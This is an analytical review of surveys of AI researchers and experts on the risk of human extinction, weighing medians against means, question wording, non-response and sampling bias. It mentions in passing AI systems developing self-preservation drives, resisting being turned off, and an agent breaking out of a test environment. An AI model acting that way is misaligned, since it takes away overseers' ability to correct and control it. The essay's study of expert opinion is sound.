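The medians are far below the means because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For example, if ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 79 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, the same as the 2023 figures for "future AI advances". If the person who answered 79 percent had said 20 instead, the mean would have dropped to 10.3 percent and the median would not have changed.

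An article that reports a 5 percent risk and one that reports 16 percent may be describing the same 1,321 people's answers, with the first using the median and the second the mean. Neither number is the field's "real" opinion. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, and a few people with extreme views can't shift it much. The mean is the more natural choice for someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust, since it gives every answer equal weight, including the 79.

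The wording affects these answers too, though much less than it affects the dates. In both years, respondents gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction from losing control of AI systems than to extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it and so can't be less likely. The 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably makes disaster easier to imagine.

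In 2023, the overall-impact question had the lowest mean of the four, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents took the arrival of HLMI for granted, both of which should have raised the answers. Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes may remind people of the other possibilities. The hundred-year deadline made little difference, either because respondents think most of the danger falls within this period or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

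Many respondents took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5 percent chance. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and was still 10 percent in 2023.

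Opinion on what to do has shifted more clearly. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. Respondents were divided on what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, with 35 percent choosing a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers may have changed their minds since 2023, but wanting to stop frontier development is different from feeling optimistic about a slower pace, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers.

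### Leading questions and interested organizers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

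The objection about assuming HLMI applies to only one of the four catastrophe questions. The other three had higher means and medians at least as high, so the assumption does not explain the results.

It is harder to answer the broader complaint that people who have never considered human extinction may take it more seriously after a researcher asks for its probability. The FAQ's reply is that half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Eighty-six percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a survey that covers many dangers can still make respondents take extinction more seriously.

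A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, suggests that the format of a question could greatly affect the answers. In the study, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

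The FAQ gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers make the same mistake. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have more practice with small probabilities, give slightly higher numbers than the rest. And the effect has turned up only once. These are decent arguments, but "5 percent" may still be simply how many people write "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, we would expect the median to stay at 5 percent, as it has in three surveys over seven years. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" format.

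Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. This criticism is fair for most of the questions. However, the version about losing control comes closest to giving a mechanism, and it received the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered them.

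Other critics questioned the project's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI dislike its influence over the agenda. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written an essay that sets out arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

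Funders could influence which questions the team includes and how it presents the answers, but they can't change the answers that thousands of respondents give. The presentation has some safeguards, because the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and released anonymized data that skeptics can use to redo the calculations. The choice of questions still reflects what the organizers find important, and no statistical check can remove that influence.

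### The 85 percent who did not respond

Participation bias may be the most serious problem. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, and 40 percent of respondents were worried, the true share of worried researchers among those contacted would be about 18 percent.

Suppose 182 of 1,000 researchers are worried. If 30 percent of the worried researchers and 10 percent of the others respond to a survey, it gets about 55 worried responses and 82 unworried ones. Worried researchers then make up 40 percent of the respondents but only 18 percent of the whole group. When worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as the others, a true share of *p* produces an observed share of 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

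So a threefold difference would more than halve the result. The differences measured so far are smaller. Grace's team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the overall rate. These gaps amount to factors of about 1.5, at which an observed 40 percent would correspond to a true 31 percent. Opinions about AI could affect response rates more than any of these characteristics, but nobody has measured the opinions of the non-respondents.

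Underrepresented groups don't seem to hold very different views on risk. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to answer. The citation figures support this, but seniority makes little difference to the results. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with 10,000 citations or more and 48 percent of those with at least twenty years in their field. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and had a higher median for extinction, 10 percent. People in Asia responded slightly less often, so this bias makes researchers in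 the field look slightly less worried than they are.

The FAQ's best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent among respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have responded because they feared AI. Only about 10 percent of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, so there can't have been very many committed activists either.

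The paper is less clear about people who had thought more. In one table, 71 percent of them give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, but in another, their median for that outcome is 5 percent. The two tables can't both be right if they describe the same group.

This evidence makes it unlikely that people worried about AI were heavily overrepresented in the survey. It is less informative about whether skeptics stayed away because they thought the exercise was misguided. Dietterich is one such skeptic, and Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for a similar reason. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents in 2024 to explain why they had not responded, only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

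In the 2023 survey, 95 percent of the people who answered one question went on to finish, so skeptics who gave up partway could not have changed the results much. In 2022 only 73 percent finished, so that year's results deserve more suspicion. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. If all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share giving it at least 5 percent would have been 49 percent instead of 58, and the median would have been just below 5 percent. The effect would be about the same if people who would give at least 5 percent were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else. The median of 5 percent is therefore more sensitive to response bias than the FAQ suggests, but it would take a much larger bias to make concern about extinction a fringe view.

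About 1,560 people who had recently published at a leading venue gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. They would make up more than 8 percent of everyone the team contacted even if all the others saw no risk.

A response rate of 15 percent is fairly normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent, but about 10 percent is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had a response rate of 4 percent. Grace's team did well by comparison, but the 85 percent who didn't respond are still a problem.

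Mitchell also complained that the team did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. The answers from the venues added in 2023 were very close to those from NeurIPS and ICML, so the results don't depend on the exact choice of machine learning conference. But ethics researchers are a separate community with different interests, and the survey doesn't show what they think.

### Experts in AI, amateurs in forecasting

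Expertise in AI research does not make someone good at predicting the next fifty years. Grace and colleagues agree, noting that experts in many fields have a poor forecasting record and that their own respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. The framing effects are further evidence, because people with a firm, well-reasoned forecast for full automation would not move it by decades when a question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and they could hardly have done so in the 16 minutes that the whole questionnaire took.

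Averaging the researchers' answers may cancel some of their errors, as it does when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but not a mistake that most of them share.

Grace makes a more modest case for the survey in the FAQ. She says it refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true. She adds that governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She does not consider the forecasts very reliable, and recommends treating them as a reason for more careful study.

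The questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a weakness acknowledged in the FAQ but mostly missed by the critics. Several respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The figures are therefore estimates of existential catastrophe in the broad sense, and respondents could give literal extinction a probability well below 5 percent.

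## Surveys of what AI researchers worry about and why they disagree

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) think that asking researchers for probabilities is the wrong way to find out what they believe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object that the AI Impacts questions treat respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey included an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the people who answered named existential risk.

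That result is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5 percent, although the two seem to conflict. The reasons they are compatible help us interpret both surveys.

### What researchers named

The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, picked 99,516 at random, and emailed them without offering payment. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, and the team based its response rate of 7.6 percent on that number. The analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the people invited. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The sample is broader than the AI Impacts one because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

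The open question drew 3,718 answers. Topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised these down to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the published shares add up to about 137 percent. The table gives the four largest categories and some others relevant here.

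| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labor |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from algorithms |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Exposure or exploitation of private information |
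| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but the team counted several closely related worries separately, including the loss of control that most arguments for existential risk depend on. If no answer fell into more than one of "existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment", the three together would make up 8.4 percent and rank fourth. If they overlapped as much as possible, they would make up 4 percent. Some of the answers about alignment had nothing to do with extinction, such as one about using AI for important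 decisions without knowing whether it serves human interests.

Other answers may have involved catastrophes that are not visible in the categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports having coded most of the answers and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Many respondents wrote about misuse, but few explained what kind they meant. Someone afraid that terrorists would use AI to engineer a pandemic would probably have been put under "malicious use", the same category as someone worried about spam.

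O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure does show that existential risk was not most researchers' main concern in mid-2024. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the survey took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The figure is much weaker evidence that extinction is getting too much attention. Scientific American reported that critics say this attention distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. But in the UCL survey, bias and privacy each drew about as many answers as existential risk did. Bias drew 4.5 percent and existential risk 3.4 percent, which is too small a difference to show that bias is a mainstream concern and existential risk a fringe one.

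### A top worry is not a probability

The share of researchers who name a danger as their top worry is a very poor measure of how likely the typical researcher thinks it is. If every researcher thought AI had a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction but was certain that it was already spreading misinformation, they might all name misinformation. Nobody would then have named extinction, even though the median estimate of its probability would be 5 percent. If instead 3 percent of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest saw no risk at all, 3 percent would name it, but the median estimate would be zero.

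Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were very concerned about misinformation, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still 5 percent.

A 5 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths. Someone who believed that number and ranked dangers by expected harm would almost certainly name extinction first. Yet few researchers did, even on the most generous count of the related categories.

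This may be partly because the two teams surveyed different people and the UCL team did not prompt anyone to think about extinction. People also tend to worry about what is near and vivid. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but who seem to live as before. But the result also somewhat supports the suspicion that many people who answer "5 percent" mean only that they can't rule extinction out. If so, the median overstates how seriously researchers take the risk.

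Of the UCL respondents, 54 percent thought that AI's benefits exceed its risks, 33 percent thought the two about equal, and 9 percent thought the risks greater. People who are enthusiastic about AI can still think it dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

### Tools and agents

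None of these results explains why one researcher fears catastrophe and another with the same training does not. Severin Field tried to find out by asking researchers about the beliefs behind their worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe in its title. It reports on 111 respondents out of 1,090 people contacted, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship program that Field also belonged to.

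Field used a language model to extract common objections from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Field turned these into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
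|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
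| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers clustered around two views of AI. On the first view, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. On the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner.

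The correlations don't quite establish Field's conclusion that experts hold two distinct worldviews. They would look much the same if researchers were spread evenly along a line from one view to the other, with most somewhere in the middle. The averages for academics and industry researchers are close to the midpoint of the scale. Field also counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak.

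Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than people in the other professions to expect AI to have drives for self-preservation. The groups differed far more on whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. So the main disagreement may be about whether people could stop an AI that resisted them, more than whether an AI would resist.

Of the sample, 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent called the risks overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

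### Does ignorance explain the skepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, and found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract has a starker figure, that only 21 percent had heard of it. That can't be right if 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and 21 percent is probably the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

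Field infers that any effort to communicate about AI safety should start with better teaching of these concepts. That might help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the terminology as part of their job. People who find the basic idea implausible may see little reason to learn it.

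Respondents could also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the sample agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a large part of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. At least 14 percent of respondents must therefore have accepted something close to the idea while having at most heard of the term. Some of the unfamiliar vocabulary came from outside AI safety, as 43 percent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a standard concept in machine learning theory.

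The sample is too small for fine comparisons. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people recruited largely through one fellowship can't tell us much about safety researchers in general. The overall percentages are somewhat more reliable, but a sample of 111 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points even before accounting for any participation bias.

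### Whether current methods lead to AGI

Researchers' doubts about catastrophe may come partly from doubts about the technology. AAAI, the scientific society behind the 2009 panel, ran a survey in 2025 that drew 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 percent of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27 percent of Field's respondents agreed that existing paradigms could produce AGI, although Field defined AGI strictly, as AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

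Yet 51 percent of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed, though the survey did not define the term. The UCL and AAAI results are consistent if many researchers expect AGI to come from ideas that nobody has had yet. The AAAI result concerns only one route to AGI and gives no date, so it does not imply that AGI is far off.

It is also weak evidence against the singularity hypothesis. If AI systems become good at research, they might find the missing ideas themselves. And the methods in use in late 2026 are not the "current approaches" that respondents had in mind when they answered.

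Researchers who expect AGI tend to have different worries from those who don't. In the UCL survey, 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Only 2 percent of the first group named hype, compared with 10 percent of the second. But the first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI seems to make some researchers fearful and others eager for faster progress. Respondents to the AAAI survey were more cautious about goals, with 77 percent putting the design of systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

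### Interviews about AI that does AI research

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

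Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of this automation, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. AAAI's 2009 panel was far less receptive to the hypothesis.

The count of twenty is limited evidence, however, because the interviewers chose people who knew the subject. They found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people in all. As with the early conference polls, this way of recruiting tends to miss skeptics, although the searches also looked for critics.

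A researcher who calls a risk severe does not necessarily expect extinction. The fears raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view, and both could happen without an existential catastrophe.

Seventeen participants described a similar path to automation, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Their predictions diverged beyond that point. Academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than people from the frontier companies.

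One possible reason is that the companies' researchers use unreleased models every day, so they would be the first to know if those models were already speeding up their work. But the difference could also arise because people who believe in an intelligence explosion have a strong motive to join a frontier company, or because employees whose salaries depend on rapid progress have a motive to believe in one. The sample of eleven current and former employees and nine academics is too small to separate these explanations.

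Academic habit may also play a part. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising, after which researchers learned to value rigorous results over predictions. If so, an academic who declines to forecast an intelligence explosion may be following a professional norm without privately thinking one unlikely. The essay adds that AI can now do so much that researchers struggle to name a concrete task that will stay out of its reach for long. If that is right, the skepticism that the interviewers heard in 2025 may have weakened since.

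The disagreement does not seem to be between universities and industry as a whole. Karanam notes that the share of researchers who named existential risk, 3 percent overall, was about the same in both, and that researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. In Field's 2025 survey, academics and industry researchers gave similar answers on most statements, while safety researchers answered differently from both. Most people who work on AI in industry do not work on frontier models.

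The gap in information could widen. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced research abilities for internal use. Their more detailed breakdown is less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models able to do AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, six gave mixed answers, and four expected public release.

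Those who expected secrecy mostly thought that a company would not want to give its rivals a tool for catching up, or that scarce computing power would be more valuable for its own research than for serving customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, a startup founder argued that companies need products and growing revenue to raise the billions of dollars they require every year. If those who expect secrecy are right, academics will be judging the singularity hypothesis from increasingly outdated systems, and the people with the best evidence will also have the largest stake in the answer.

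### How fast to go

The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them, but almost all wanted more transparency. Field's 2025 respondents also disagreed about how soon AGI should be built. Twenty-three percent wanted it as soon as possible, 28 percent wanted it soon but not at full speed, 42 percent said "eventually, but not soon", and 7 percent said never.

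Opinion may have since moved towards caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The November survey that Sandle covered, in which a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, is also consistent with such a shift.

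## Safety specialists, policy experts and staff of AI companies

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in the AI Impacts surveys.

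The attendees disagreed a lot. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more. Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question, which also means that the 25 percent is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization broke down. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

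Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the disagreement. The organizers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the risk estimates.

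The organizers acknowledged that their sample probably overrepresents people who already thought these risks deserved attention. One critic described the exercise as inviting people who share a set of ideas, giving them memos by the most prominent proponents of those ideas, and then polling them. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The dispute was mainly about a question on funding priorities, but the choice of attendees matters for the risk estimates too.

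In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at places including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 who replied gave a median of 30 percent and a mean of 40 percent. The five who named MIRI as their employer averaged about 80 percent, compared with about 28 percent for those who named another employer.

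Around the same time, another team asked 75 similar researchers about existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse. The median answer was only 10 percent and the mean 23, although including misuse should have raised the estimates. Just one of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The form also listed fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger couldn't fully explain the large difference between the two surveys.

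He also overestimated his colleagues' concern. Before the survey, he predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10 percent chance of a drastically worse future because of unsolved safety problems. Of the 19 respondents who were safety researchers at those organizations, 11 (58 percent) did.

### A book talk at Harvard

These surveys can't separate the effects of self-selection and expertise, but a survey of the audience at a public lecture is a cleaner example. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Only ten of them called themselves experts.

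The main question, which AI Impacts had also put to AI researchers, was how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. The audience's median answer was the range from 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers.

Self-selection is the obvious explanation, since people who find the idea silly are unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title. Differences between the surveys may also have contributed. Respondents to the Harvard version were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. AI had also advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered.

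The event itself had a smaller effect. After about an hour of talk, discussion and audience questions, the mean had risen by 6 percentage points and the median answer had moved up to the range from 60 to 80 percent. Twenty-nine people had raised their estimates, six had lowered them, and the other 54 had not moved. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, whereas none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. (Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them, though the poll was anonymous.)

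The audience's median was about twice that of the Summit attendees, who work on these risks professionally. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that estimates don't simply rise with knowledge of the subject. The audience had chosen to attend the talk, and this self-selection alone may explain its higher estimates.

### Catastrophes far smaller than extinction

Two other studies from 2026 produced alarming percentages for events that most people would survive.

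*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to whoever has the highest status, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question.

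The team presented 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or human rights. They did this twice, first assuming that organizations and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks.

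| Risk | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030.

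None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert could be certain that AI will help criminals steal $100 billion and still think there is no chance that it will end humanity. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030.

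Adding the risks together would also be a mistake, because they overlap heavily. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon is both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, so the experts may have counted the same disaster several times. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. With overlap, the averages alone are consistent with a combined chance as low as 21.5 percent, the figure for the largest single risk. The team did not ask for a combined probability.

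Selection also affects this study. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and participants rated only the risks they specialized in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

The second study, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), reports on a survey of people whose main concern is national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026. Of 350 people invited, 111 completed it, and 87 percent of those had worked for the US government. Twenty-six percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050.

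The same people also answered a question about extinction, and a majority put the chance of AI causing it within fifty years below 1 percent. These practitioners therefore take very large disasters seriously but mostly regard extinction as remote. The survey is unusually useful because it put both questions to the same people, so the difference in answers can't come from a difference in respondents.

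Their answers on loss of control are harder to interpret. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Anyone who took that to mean a permanent loss of control over the world could hardly put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Many probably meant something smaller, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and does some damage before people stop it.

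This group was less worried about extinction than the Summit attendees, and a later expected date for AGI probably doesn't explain the difference. The group's median date was 2032, a year earlier than the Summit's, though it was asked about AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, while the Summit attendees were asked about automating jobs. The two groups seem to agree roughly on when AGI will come but disagree on what will happen afterward. How much they disagree is unclear, because the Summit's question about extinction also covered disempowerment and had a later deadline.

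Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they find acceptable. Of these, 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above the acceptable level, including about nine who picked the same range for both. The 34 make up 31 percent of the whole sample, so the report's foreword overstates the result when it attributes this view to a majority of respondents.

The institute recruited participants through professional networks and personal recommendations. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample may overrepresent people interested in AI risk, which would make the low extinction estimates more surprising.

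### What insiders have said in public

Because surveys of AI company staff are scarce, much of the evidence about their views comes from public statements. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

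The signatories agreed only that the risk of extinction deserves the same sort of attention as nuclear war, although the press release's headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Someone could have signed whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 50 percent.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which has grown to 1,386 signatures, warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction, so it is better evidence about the singularity hypothesis than about existential risk. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI all signed, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nobody has counted the employees who saw the statement and chose not to sign,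 so it can't show how common these views are inside the companies.

That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported replies from two colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

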